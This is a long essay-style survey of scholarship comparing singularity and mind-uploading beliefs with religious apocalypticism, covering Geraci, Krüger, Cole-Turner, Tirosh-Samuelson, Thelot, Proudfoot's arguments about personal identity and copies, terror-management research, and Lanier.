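Bringsjord and his co-authors asked what grounds anyone had for expecting superintelligence. Robert Geraci asked, in three publications, why popular books about robots read so much like ancient prophecy, and what that did for robotics. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared the robotics books with early Jewish and Christian texts. In a book of the same name, Geraci (2010) examined research funding and life in online virtual worlds. In "The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI", published the same year, he traced the belief in magazines, engineering societies and government.

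He uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean popular science that promises that people will become immortal by uploading their minds and that the dead will return as software. Its main texts are two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### From Revelation to *Mind Children*

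In 2008 Geraci named three elements of early apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found a counterpart to each in the robotics books.

Alienation here means a sense that something in the world keeps people from the life they ought to have. In texts such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation, evil powers make good people suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil blame the body, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think before they die. Moravec wrote that the worst part of a person's death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".

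The ancient writers expected God to defeat evil soon and set up a kingdom free of it. Moravec expected intelligent machines to spread across the universe and turn it into one enormous thinking entity he called the "Mind Fire". Kurzweil predicted that intelligence would fill "dumb" matter until the universe woke up.

In the ancient texts, sinful people cannot enter God's kingdom as they are, so they receive glorified, angelic bodies. Moravec described his equivalent as a surgical operation, in a passage that Oliver Krüger's *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (2005) quotes at length. A robot surgeon opens the skull, scans a thin layer of brain, writes a program that models it and installs the program in a computer, then repeats this with the next layer. At the end the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient wakes up in the machine. Moravec and Kurzweil thought that people would later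 not need even robot bodies, because virtual ones would be enough. Both also expected future computers to simulate dead people so closely that the copies would be as good as the originals. Kurzweil hopes to bring back his father in this way.

Geraci later put dualism first on the list. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson 2019) describes a universe split into mind and body, with matching splits between machine and biology and between software and hardware. Kurzweil thought the law of accelerating returns had fixed the outcome in advance, as the ancient writers thought God had. Moravec's future, like Revelation's, has two stages. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's version, machines first give people an easy tribal life, like the one in Eden,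 and only afterwards do minds leave their bodies behind.

The comparison holds up well for these two authors. The passages are central to their books, and Geraci cites them by page. Kurzweil has more or less accepted the description. When AP (2025) asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

Still, part of the fit follows from the definition. If Apocalyptic AI is defined as writing that promises uploading and resurrection, all of it will promise new bodies. Warwick, who did not expect people to leave their bodies, did not fit, and Geraci recorded him as an exception. The complaints about the body, the claim that the outcome is certain and the two stages are stronger evidence for the comparison, because the definition did not guarantee them.

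### Robotics labs, Second Life and Japan

To find out who held the belief, Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, an online world where people meet through virtual bodies. In an interview with AI and Faith, he listed his methods as fieldwork, the study of science fiction, techniques from the social study of technology, and "the hodgepodge of methods" that scholars of religion and science generally use.

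His best evidence that the belief works like a religion comes from Second Life, where he found residents who had adopted Apocalyptic AI as a worldview that gave meaning to what they did there. Many already wanted to live in such a place forever.

Geraci found less evidence in the laboratories. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Older faculty members knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. Quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci concluded that the apocalyptic imagination permeates robotics communities but is not conspicuous there. A simpler reading is that roboticists knew about the idea and did not much care. He partly concedes this when he writes that Western robotics research "does not and cannot depend" on the religious promises.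 He also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, with the website robots.net helping to promote the survey, and found that 30 percent of respondents had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. Volunteers for such a survey are probably more interested in the subject than most hobbyists, and some may have read Kurzweil without believing him.

Geraci used Japan as a comparison, because if a society's religion shapes what its people expect of robots, a society with another religion should expect something else. In Shinto, spiritual power, or *kami*, can be present in rocks, rivers and things people make. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests performed rites when factories installed robots, and workers brought the machines flowers. In 1928 some Japanese prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built for the celebration of the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro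 Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, although he denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. In all these examples, robots are part of the existing world rather than a way to leave the body or escape from the world.

The contrast between Japan and the United States suggests that the technology itself does not inevitably lead people to dream of uploading. It is weak evidence about religion, because the two countries also differ in many other ways, including their labour markets and popular fiction. Geraci called the research on Japan "tentative first steps" and said that nobody knew how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there.

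### Money, prestige and truth

Geraci thought this mattered because the promises attract money and attention. In his 2010 book, he argues that Apocalyptic AI promotes public and private funding for robotics and AI, and the *Zygon* paper gives examples.

The National Science Foundation and the US Department of Commerce sponsored a conference in 2001 on using new technologies to improve human performance. One of its organisers, William Sims Bainbridge, was a programme director at the foundation. He later became a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make mind uploading possible. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and in 2007 a report from Congress's Joint Economic Committee cited him and discussed the singularity. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, opened at a NASA research park in California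 with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

These examples show that believers had access to powerful people and that some held influential jobs, but not how much money the belief raised. Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but he does not say what Congress would have spent without Kurzweil. Legislators could also have wanted the better materials and medicines expected from nanotechnology without any interest in living forever. Singularity University is a clearer case, because people gave money to a school named after the belief.

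Geraci takes no side on whether the predictions are true. He says the promises are important "whether or not they are plausible", and immediately adds that many experts believe they are. He expects advocates to influence policy "regardless of whether a singularity ever occurs". He does not try to refute Kurzweil, and gives no argument that uploading would fail or that machines will stay below the human level.

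He is less restrained about where the belief came from. In the *Zygon* abstract, he calls it "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". He is more careful in the conclusion, where he admits that nobody could have predicted the wish for uploading by studying ancient Christianity, and claims only that one can see in hindsight how the wish arises from that tradition. He also calls this kind of transhumanism an "authentic fake", a phrase he borrows from the historian of religions David Chidester, meaning a fraudulent set of practices that does real religious work. He does not argue for the word "fraudulent", which fits poorly with his neutrality.

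### Another family tree

Krüger had studied the same authors before Geraci named them, and he thought scholars were too quick to see old religion in their work. He disputed the claim that Moravec and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky were modern Gnostics. The ancient Gnostics believed that an evil power had made the material world and that the human mind was a piece of the true God trapped in a body. They despised the body, especially sex.

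Krüger replied that Moravec, Minsky and Kurzweil are materialists who do not believe in a soul. They consider the body obsolete, like vinyl records after the compact disc, but not wicked. They also do not want to give up bodily life. Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to virtual sex, and the physicist Frank Tipler, whom Krüger puts in the same group, assured his students that there would be sex in heaven. They measure progress in calculations per second, and by that standard the brain is slow. Krüger called this reasoning utilitarian.

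He traced the central idea to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its founder, Norbert Wiener, described a human being as a pattern of information, and in 1950 he speculated about scanning a body and transmitting the person as a message. Moravec's proposal to store the message in a computer was a small extension of this idea.

Krüger's evidence weakens one of Geraci's parallels, though he wrote before Geraci's articles appeared and was not answering them. Moravec and Kurzweil do find the body frustrating, which is a mild form of alienation. But their complaint is about processing speed, which is not really equivalent to the ancient war between good and evil.

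Krüger's book *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* ("Virtuality and Immortality") gives the movement a longer ancestry. According to Perez and van Rijn's (2022) review of the 2019 edition, it includes a materialist reading of Descartes, the Enlightenment's faith in steady progress, and nineteenth-century ideas about evolution and eugenics. It also includes Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a twentieth-century Jesuit palaeontologist who believed that the universe was evolving towards a final union with God, the Omega Point. Teilhard is a Christian ancestor, but a much later one than the Book of Revelation. Krüger also argues that calling the movement a religion doesn't help, because its members differ too much and technology is too central to it.

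Which account is right depends on which similarities count as evidence of descent. Editors of old manuscripts face the same problem. If two copies of a text share an odd mistake, one probably descends from the other, or both from a common source, but shared correct wording proves little, since both scribes may have copied good originals. Many of Geraci's parallels are like shared correct wording. People everywhere dislike dying, and those who also think that the mind is a program may arrive at uploading without being influenced by Paul. James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, describes the wish to transform human existence as ancient and found across cultures, which makes it poor evidence of descent from any one of them. The two stages are the parallel most like a shared mistake, but Moravec had a practical reason for putting an age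 of leisure first, since he expected machines to take over the work before anyone could copy a brain.

### Kurzweil beside Hal Lindsey

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with the American evangelical Hal Lindsey. Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, described the end of the world as a series of coming news events.

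Lindsey's account begins with the rapture. Seven years of tribulation follow, under an Antichrist who at first brings peace. Jesus then returns and reigns for a thousand years, then pulls apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides the history of the cosmos into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through matter, first locally and then everywhere. He also mentions speculation that advanced civilisations might leave this universe for new ones they have made, an idea that reminded Cole-Turner of the rapture.

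Cole-Turner found that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the great changes will come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. But Lindsey thought that God would bring the changes about and that technology mostly made things worse. Kurzweil thought that technology would bring them about, at least until superhuman intelligence took over, and something like God appears only at the end of his account. Lindsey's story also needs Satan and the Antichrist, while Kurzweil's has no villain. Cole-Turner thought that Kurzweil's confidence in the outcome put him nearer to gentler evangelicals such as Rob Bell, who wrote *Love Wins*.

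The pairing is useful because Lindsey came close to giving a date. He read Jesus's remark that "this generation" would not pass away as meaning about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948, a period that ended in 1988. Cole-Turner observed that when such forecasts fail, the broader faith may survive while believers revise the details, as the first Christians did when the dead did not rise within a few decades. He said it remained to be seen whether Kurzweil's followers would do the same. He also left the cause of the likeness open. Centuries of Christianity might have taught Western readers to expect a transformed future, or technologists might be inventing a religion of their own.

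### A secularist faith, and a welcome for it

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, widened the subject from AI to transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, argued that transhumanism turns religious hopes into secular ones and credits technology with the power to save. Within the movement, she distinguished people who want to improve human health and abilities now, whom she considered plainly secular, from people who hope for immortality in computers, whose thinking she considered full of religious themes. Many critics of the singularity should have made the same distinction.

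Tirosh-Samuelson also acknowledged that the answer depends on how one defines religion. She wrote that scholars agree that world religions share at least some items from a list that includes supernatural beings, ritual, a moral code, prayer, and a group with its own worldview and way of life. She then listed what transhumanism has in common with traditional religions: the pursuit of perfection, a wish to end poverty and sickness, a belief that history is moving forward, and a concern with transcendence. Her argument has a gap, because the two lists barely overlap and most of the second would also fit a secular reformer, such as a Victorian campaigner for clean drinking water. She concluded that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures", although she expected it to develop rituals only later.

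Tirosh-Samuelson's particular cases are more persuasive than her definition. The biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, had published *Religion Without Revelation* thirty years earlier. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, proposed that humanity should unite to raise the dead by scientific means. He influenced Russian space scientists, and the Russian Transhumanist Association adopted his view when it formed in 2003. A historian can document this descent person by person. Tirosh-Samuelson allowed that Kurzweil, who shares Fedorov's hope, may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology.

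The philosopher Eric Steinhart drew some of the same parallels and welcomed them. In *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind*, Steinhart (2012) urged philosophers of religion to take an interest in Chalmers's subject. The theologian John Hick had suggested that God could raise the dead by creating exact replicas of them in another world, and Steinhart called uploading a secular model of this theory. He argued that if a computer could run a faithful copy of a person, resurrection would no longer be a mystery and people could discuss it as a topic in computer science. This assumes that the copy would be the same person, which Diane Proudfoot questioned.

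An old objection to the argument that God designed the universe is that someone must then have designed God. Steinhart proposed reversing this regress so that it starts with a very simple god, which designs a slightly better one, which designs a better one still, just as each machine in Good's loop builds its successor. "These gods are just big computers," he wrote. In his account, every god makes the best universe it can, and later universes are better.

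Steinhart plainly did not mean the religious parallel as an insult, but it has a drawback. He accepted that if the singularity did not happen as predicted, sceptics could dismiss Kurzweil's laws of progress as pseudo-science. He then suggested that believers could reply that our universe may be too primitive and that the singularity will happen in one of its descendants. He noted that this makes the singularity much harder to refute. It also removes the best feature of Vinge's version, which named a finding about hardware that would have counted against it, and so brings the belief closer to the faith that critics said it was.

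### The checklist and smallpox

A list of similarities means little until we know how easily other things match it. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The table compares this campaign with the robotics books and with a bare warning that superintelligent machines might kill everyone.

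| Feature | Moravec and Kurzweil | Smallpox campaign | Warning about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the world as it is | The body is slow and dies | Smallpox kills about two million people a year | Not needed; the aim is to keep this world |
| A perfect new world | A universe of thinking machines | A world without smallpox | None promised |
| Transformed bodies | Minds in machines | Immune bodies | None |
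| Within a generation | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Outcome fixed in advance | Yes | No | Usually no |

The smallpox campaign fits four of the five apocalyptic features if they are read loosely, even though it was a sober forecast that came true within months of its target. It does not fit on a strict reading, because ending one disease does not create a heaven or give people angelic bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil still fit, since they promised a transformed cosmos and endless life. The checklist can therefore distinguish some cases, as long as its users do not loosen it to include one more.

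Geraci's choice of features is also open to question. The ancient texts he uses have a God who reveals the future and defeats evil, and Revelation ends with a judgment that separates the saved from the damned. Moravec's and Kurzweil's books have no judgment, and nobody in them is damned. If Geraci's list had included revelation, judgment and punishment, the match would have been much poorer. His three features are important in the ancient texts, and he notes that evolution replaces God in the robotics books. But the fit is close partly because of the features he chose.

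The warning about superintelligence fits the apocalyptic reading least well, because someone who fears superintelligence may be content with the world and with having a body. The warning does resemble Revelation in the scale of the event and, often, in the claim that it is near.

### From salvation to doom

Geraci's original pattern therefore had to be broadened to cover fear. The historian Domenico Agostini told AP that in the ancient world "apocalyptic is not negative", and that people have since completely changed the word's meaning. Geraci and Robinson made the same distinction in 2019, writing that an apocalypse is properly a text of divine revelation, but that people now use the word for the end of the world from any cause, including nuclear war. They added that many interpret AI in that light. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whose essay they introduced, argued that both the hopes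 and the fears about AI stem from anxiety. In the same collection, Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci for overlooking the history of race and colonialism.

Warnings about AI count as apocalyptic in the popular sense of the word, but Geraci's evidence does not apply to them. He showed that mind uploading resembles the glorified bodies Paul described, whereas the only likeness between the warnings and scripture is that everyone might die.

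Geraci's 2025 comments to AP mostly kept to the old pattern. He said the language had hardly changed since he began studying it, and described it as Christianity with God replaced by some cosmic law that leads to the same glorious future. Its spread had surprised him. "What was once very weird is kind of everywhere," he said. He added that the fantasy, "true or not", had made little money twenty years earlier, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI now had a financial incentive to say that human-level AI was close. That incentive is a good reason to discount what Altman says, whether or not the belief resembles a religion.

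The same article shows how far the fears about AI have separated from the hopes. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped to organise a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, regards uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. But he also made the critics' charge against ideas like Kurzweil's, saying that the scientific case for them was "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife".

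Some recent writers have looked in AI for the missing parts of the apocalypse story. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, finds a parallel to hell in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. His example is Roko's Basilisk, an idea posted on the LessWrong forum by a contributor writing as Roko, who imagined a future superintelligence that would torture people who had known it might exist and had not helped to create it. Epstein calls the idea larger and more influential than Way of the Future, a church for the worship of AI that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities. But Epstein gives no count of people who believe in the Basilisk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned discussion of it. Levandowski's church is the better-supported example. It closed in 2021, and when he restarted it in 2023 he said that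 a couple of thousand people were joining him.

In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) considered religion in a future with intelligent machines. The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* argues that critical studies of AI need the study of religion.

Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (February 2026) is the fullest attempt to fit fears about AI into this scheme. Thelot divided apocalyptic stories into six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, rescue by a higher power, and utopia. In the AI version, the soiled world is the imperfect human body, and the prophecy is that technology will free people from it. The tribulation is lost jobs and social upheaval. Then a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens everyone, a brilliant researcher works out how to give it the right ones, and an age of abundance follows.

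Hardly anyone believes this whole story, because Thelot took the opening and the ending from optimists such as Kurzweil and the danger in the middle from people who disagree with them. She writes that in both the Christian and the AI narratives the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise. But people who campaign against building superintelligence do so because they think the disaster is avoidable, and they expect nothing good to come of it.

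Geraci had concluded from the likeness that scientists and the public should openly debate the religious claims in the robotics books. Thelot went further, and thought the warnings mattered less to policymakers than to anyone curious about very old, repressed fears. Her own example counts against this. To show that the rescue need not be divine, she mentions scientists who work out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid. A real asteroid heading for the earth would fit her stages as well as AI does, but that would be no reason for governments to ignore the astronomers. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a small asteroid in a test by crashing a spacecraft into it.

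She has a better point about who would benefit. In Christian accounts of the end, a judgment decides who enters the kingdom, and she asks who could afford to upload or to leave the planet. This adds the judgment that the robotics books seemed to lack, with money rather than faith determining who is saved. But it is an objection only to those promises, and doesn't address a danger that would kill rich and poor alike.

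Russell Johnson, who works in religious studies at the University of Chicago, observed in Sightings' *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that religious predictions of the end and warnings about AI both tend to be conditional, which Thelot's scheme obscures. Some people will survive if they are faithful, or if engineers give AI human values. He thought the warnings mostly made the technology look powerful and worth buying, and he cited a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth several times. That may well be how the warnings affect investors. But the condition also distinguishes them from the texts Geraci began with, in which God has already settled the outcome. A closer biblical parallel is the Book of Jonah, which Johnson mentions for another purpose. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, the people changed their ways, and the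 city survived.

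## Living on as software: science or faith?

Geraci took no side on whether uploading would work. But in *Software Immortals*, Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, compared uploading with religious salvation and then argued that its promoters had no workable account of how a person could survive it.

She called the belief of Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and Bostrom techno-supernaturalism, a fusion of science and religion. By her account, they promise an immortal, meaningful and blissful life in software and say the promise rests on science alone. She did not apply the label to everyone who thinks uploading is feasible. She left out the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for example, who thinks it is.

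Geraci had compared the robotics books with apocalypses, but Proudfoot mostly compared them with theology. The twelfth-century rabbi Moses Maimonides described the body as only the carrier of the soul and believed that souls in the world to come would have no bodies. Tipler replaced the soul with a program that runs on the brain. Resurrection became simulation, and in Moravec's version superintelligent archaeologists reconstruct the dead from surviving traces. As a counterpart to heaven, Proudfoot cited Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which promises joys beyond human imagination. Maimonides had likewise said that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the afterlife.

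Proudfoot thought a promise nobody can understand has little content. Someone deaf from birth may have good reason to think music is worth hearing, but only because hearing people can tell her so. Nobody can tell us from experience that posthuman life is worth having.

The comparison fits Tipler best, because he drew it himself, and Bostrom worst. Bostrom accepted that a posthuman might be too different from the original human to be the same person, but thought posthumans worth creating anyway, which is not a promise of resurrection. However, he also wrote that backup copies would improve one's life expectancy, and Proudfoot reasonably complained of mixed signals.

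### What has to survive

Proudfoot argued that faster computers and better brain scanners cannot show that anyone would survive uploading, because that also requires a theory of what makes a later being the same person as an earlier one. Kurzweil's theory was patternism, which holds that a person is a pattern of information. Moravec called the rest "mere jelly". On this view, a human being and an uploaded program are the same person if and only if the brain and the program have the same pattern.

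The usual argument for patternism is that the body replaces its atoms over a lifetime while some of the pattern stays. Proudfoot replied that a body can change its parts and remain the same body, so the argument does not show that the body is irrelevant. She also found patternists vague about what the pattern was. Moravec's illustration involved copying atoms, while Kurzweil sometimes meant the brain and nervous system and sometimes personality, memory and skills. An engineer would need to know which to decide what to leave out. A later theorist might fill this gap, but Proudfoot's main argument was that patternism contradicts itself.

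### One mind, two programs

Suppose Marta dies, and technicians start two programs from the same perfect scan of her brain. One lives on the Web and the other controls a robot near a distant star. Patternism then runs into trouble:

1. The Web program has Marta's pattern, so it is Marta.
2. The robot's program has Marta's pattern, so it is Marta.
3. If each of them is Marta, they are the same person as each other.
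4. But the Web program has just heard a piece of news that the robot will not hear for years, so they seem to be two people.

"The same" here means one and the same thing, as the morning star and the evening star are both Venus, rather than two things that are alike, such as two new coins.

Marta's family could say that only one of the two programs is Marta, but they would have no reason to pick one over the other. They could also say that neither is Marta. Proudfoot argued that, in that case, a single program would not have been Marta either, because whether a program is a mere copy does not depend on whether a second one exists.

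The simplest solution is to run only one program at a time. Believers do not want this, since Moravec recommended many scattered copies as protection against death. Proudfoot also dismissed it as a merely practical reply to a logical problem, but she did so too quickly. The philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that whether someone survives can depend on whether a second, equally good successor exists. A patternist who agrees with Nozick has to accept the very strange, but not contradictory, result that starting a second program light years away ends Marta's life without changing the first.

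Moravec accepted that both programs are Marta. He treated a person as a type, much as a song is the same song when two bands play it at once. But he also allowed that the copies would become different people as their experiences diverged, which brings the contradiction back. If the Web program and the robot's program each remain the same person over the next year, then the two are still one person at the end of it, which Moravec denied.

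Another reply does not depend on identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person who leaves suitable successors may not be identical to any of them, but that this is about as good as ordinary survival. Chalmers suggested a similar move. Proudfoot answered that whatever survives is then "not me". This identifies a drawback of Parfit's view but does not show that it is serious enough to justify rejecting the view. If one faithful copy would have been worth having, it is hard to see why a second should leave Marta as badly off as having none.

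Proudfoot conceded that a more technical theory might succeed. On one such theory, people extend through time as roads extend through space, so two people could share a childhood the way two roads share a stretch before they fork.

### Upgrades and half-truths

Patternism has trouble even with a single program. Software people are supposed to keep improving themselves, but if a person is only a pattern, changing the pattern ends the person. Tipler required only that the old and new patterns be "sufficiently close". But each of a hundred upgrades may leave Marta close to her previous version, while the last version is nothing like the first. The first and last Marta would then be different people by Tipler's test, even though each version is the same person as the one before, which implies that the first and last are the same person too.

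Proudfoot then offered her opponents a solution that her colleague Jack Copeland had suggested. It uses fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. After a small upgrade, "this is Marta" might be true to degree 0.99, and after a thorough one to degree 0.7. If there are two copies, each might be Marta to degree 0.5, while it is completely false that the copies are the same person. No contradiction follows, because if A is only partly identical to B, and B to C, A need not be identical to C.

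Proudfoot doubted that this was enough. Nobody had explained what a half-true identity would mean, and the philosopher Gareth Evans had argued in 1978 that there cannot be one. Suppose it is indefinite whether the program is Marta. The program then has the property of being indefinitely identical to Marta, which Marta lacks because she is definitely Marta. Because they differ in a property, the program is not Marta, which conflicts with the supposition that the matter was indefinite. Philosophers dispute whether "being indefinitely identical to Marta" is a genuine property, and Proudfoot called the result only a *prima facie* paradox.

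She added that, intuitively, a person survives only if it is fully true that the person survives. This is less obvious in some ordinary cases. The children of a woman with severe dementia may not know whether to say their mother is still there, and it isn't clear that any further fact would settle the question.

A footnote in the chapter weakens the whole argument more than any of these rescues. In it, Proudfoot observed that theories requiring the body to continue face a similar problem. If a surgeon could put each half of a living brain into a different body, both patients would have an equal claim to be the original. Division is therefore a puzzle for most accounts of what a person is, not just those involving computers, and nobody has a finished theory of personal identity. People don't need such a theory to go on living, but a patternist might let a scanner destroy her brain, risking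 her life on the theory being right.

### Heylighen's reply

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, wrote the reply printed with Proudfoot's chapter. He accepted the religious parallel and thought it obvious that religion had directly inspired the technological version. He had good evidence for this in the case of Tipler, whom he described as a devout Catholic. For Moravec and Bostrom, he offered only the general argument that even an atheist cannot avoid the influence of an idea as widespread as the afterlife.

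Heylighen dismissed the argument about identity as "analytic nitpicking". He wrote that personal identity is vague and fluid, and that philosophers are wrong to apply to it the rule that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Almost everything about him had changed in forty years, he argued, and he was the same person only because the rough outline of his body and personality had continued. A program that an AI made decades after his death would lack this continuity, as well as his body and surroundings, so it would not be him.

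Heylighen therefore reached much the same conclusion about resurrection with a shorter argument. But his complaint about nitpicking doesn't address the problem of the two copies. Marta's programs may disagree about who owns her house, and saying that identity is fluid won't settle the dispute.

His own standard also allows some technological immortality. He thought a person could in principle survive if engineers gradually replaced the parts of the body with electronics that kept up a rich exchange with the world. Chalmers, too, was more confident that a person would survive gradual replacement than sudden copying. But once Marta is fully electronic, someone could presumably make a second Marta from her, which raises the question of copies again.

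### Where the faith comes in

Proudfoot also argued that these believers held their views partly on faith. Kurzweil conceded that if someone copied him while he was alive, the copy would not be him, even if he then died. This contradicts patternism, yet he kept patternism as his "personal philosophy". Proudfoot compared this with Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what appears to our understanding to be false. The criticism is fair, because Kurzweil accepted a counterexample to his theory and did not revise the theory to address it.

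Proudfoot's second example is weaker. Kurzweil held that no objective test can prove that anything is conscious, but said he would accept an entity as conscious if it seemed conscious. She likened this to Luther's demand that believers disregard reason. But people have no better proof of one another's consciousness, and we don't usually call it faith to believe that our neighbours feel pain.

The plans for raising the dead come closest to faith in the ordinary sense. The traces people leave behind fit indefinitely many pasts, and Proudfoot found no explanation of how future machines would pick the real one. She also saw no reason why they would try to resurrect anyone. Tipler argued that machines would honour humans as their ultimate parents, because honouring parents is a universal moral principle. Proudfoot replied that they might feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

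### Does fear of death explain it?

Proudfoot used terror management theory to explain the appeal of uploading. According to this theory, people want to stay alive but know that they will die, and they control the resulting terror by believing that they can outlast death. They may hope to do so literally, through an afterlife, or symbolically, through a nation or a body of work. Vail, Kosloff and colleagues (2012) argued that religions have lasted largely because they promise literal immortality. Proudfoot suggested that the singularity could be a new therapy for the same anxiety.

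In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about a topic such as television or dental pain. After a few minutes' distraction, they judge something that bears on their values. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes two classic measures: how much bail people would set for a prostitute, and how much they dislike the writer of an anti-American essay. The theory predicts that thinking about death makes people harsher. A 2010 analysis of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35, which is substantial for social psychology.

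That evidence looks much weaker now. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues repeated a classic experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants and found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Treger and colleagues failed to find the expected effect in five studies, although they had not designed these as replications. Sætrevik and Sjåstad reported two more failures, one with 784 participants, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*.

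Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested an earlier step with 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories. Writing about death did bring death-related words to mind, but only slightly. People completing 25 word fragments produced an average of 0.17 more such words. The effect was strongest immediately, although most terror management researchers expect it to grow after a delay. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed more than 600 studies and concluded that some effects are real but that many may be spurious. It recommended that researchers assume a correlation of 0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation between people, compared with 12 percent for the older figure.

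Psychologists have also studied attitudes to uploading. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues asked 221 visitors to a Finnish library to read about a scientist who uploads his mind. Those with more anxiety about death approved more strongly of what he did. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues surveyed 1,007 people and found average approval of 4.58 on a seven-point scale among those who believed in no afterlife, and 3.91 among those who believed in one. One would expect this if uploading were a substitute for heaven. But both studies found only correlations, and they measured whether people thought uploading was morally acceptable, not whether they thought it would work.

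The closest experiments are about medicine that would extend life indefinitely. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, found that reminders of death increased support for such medicine and reduced belief in an afterlife among less religious participants. Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020), in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*, reported that the idea of natural immortality reduced atheists' defensive reactions to death, while the idea of an afterlife did not. The second finding depends on the same defensive reaction that the large replications failed to find. None of these studies tested whether fear of death makes people believe that uploading will work, so Proudfoot's explanation remains a plausible guess. As she said, even if it were correct, it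 would not make the singularity hypothesis false.

### A copy can still do the work

If the argument about copies is sound, nobody can escape death by having a program made from her brain, and the main promise in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books fails. The program might still be as clever as Marta, and it could do her job whether it is Marta or a new person who remembers her life. The ease of copying that makes her survival doubtful would also make uploads more powerful as a workforce. Bostrom pointed out that people could copy an uploaded worker very quickly, so the supply of skilled labour could grow exponentially.

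Proudfoot questioned forecasts of human-level AI. She cited several critics of Kurzweil and observed that Moore's projections were about chips and gave no reason to expect machine thought to speed up at the same rate. Those doubts are separate from her argument about identity, which does not challenge Chalmers's three premises.

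## Jaron Lanier's claim that AI is a myth and a religion

While Proudfoot asked whether believers could get what they hoped for, Jaron Lanier was more interested in how their hope affected everyone else in the meantime, including the engineers who worked beside them and the people who used their products. He had helped to invent virtual reality and had spent decades in the industry he was criticising, so he could take some of his examples from software he had worked on.

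### "The First Church of Robotics"

In 2009 Lanier told Rolling Stone that the singularity was a new religion. He gave his reasons in "The First Church of Robotics", an essay for the New York Times in August 2010. Some engineers hoped to digitise people and join them in one enormous mind. Wiggins, in *What Hath AI Wrought*, quotes Lanier's reply that no sensor can detect a soul, so nobody could verify that a person's consciousness had survived the process. Lanier argued that all ideas about consciousness and souls rest on faith, and concluded that the engineers had founded "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture".

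Like Proudfoot's argument about copies, the missing sensor is a problem for uploading and not for Good's loop.

Wiggins, a scholar of religion, doubted that the label "religion" was very informative. Specialists cannot agree on what a religion is, and some conservatives call atheism one, so the label can be applied to almost anyone's beliefs.

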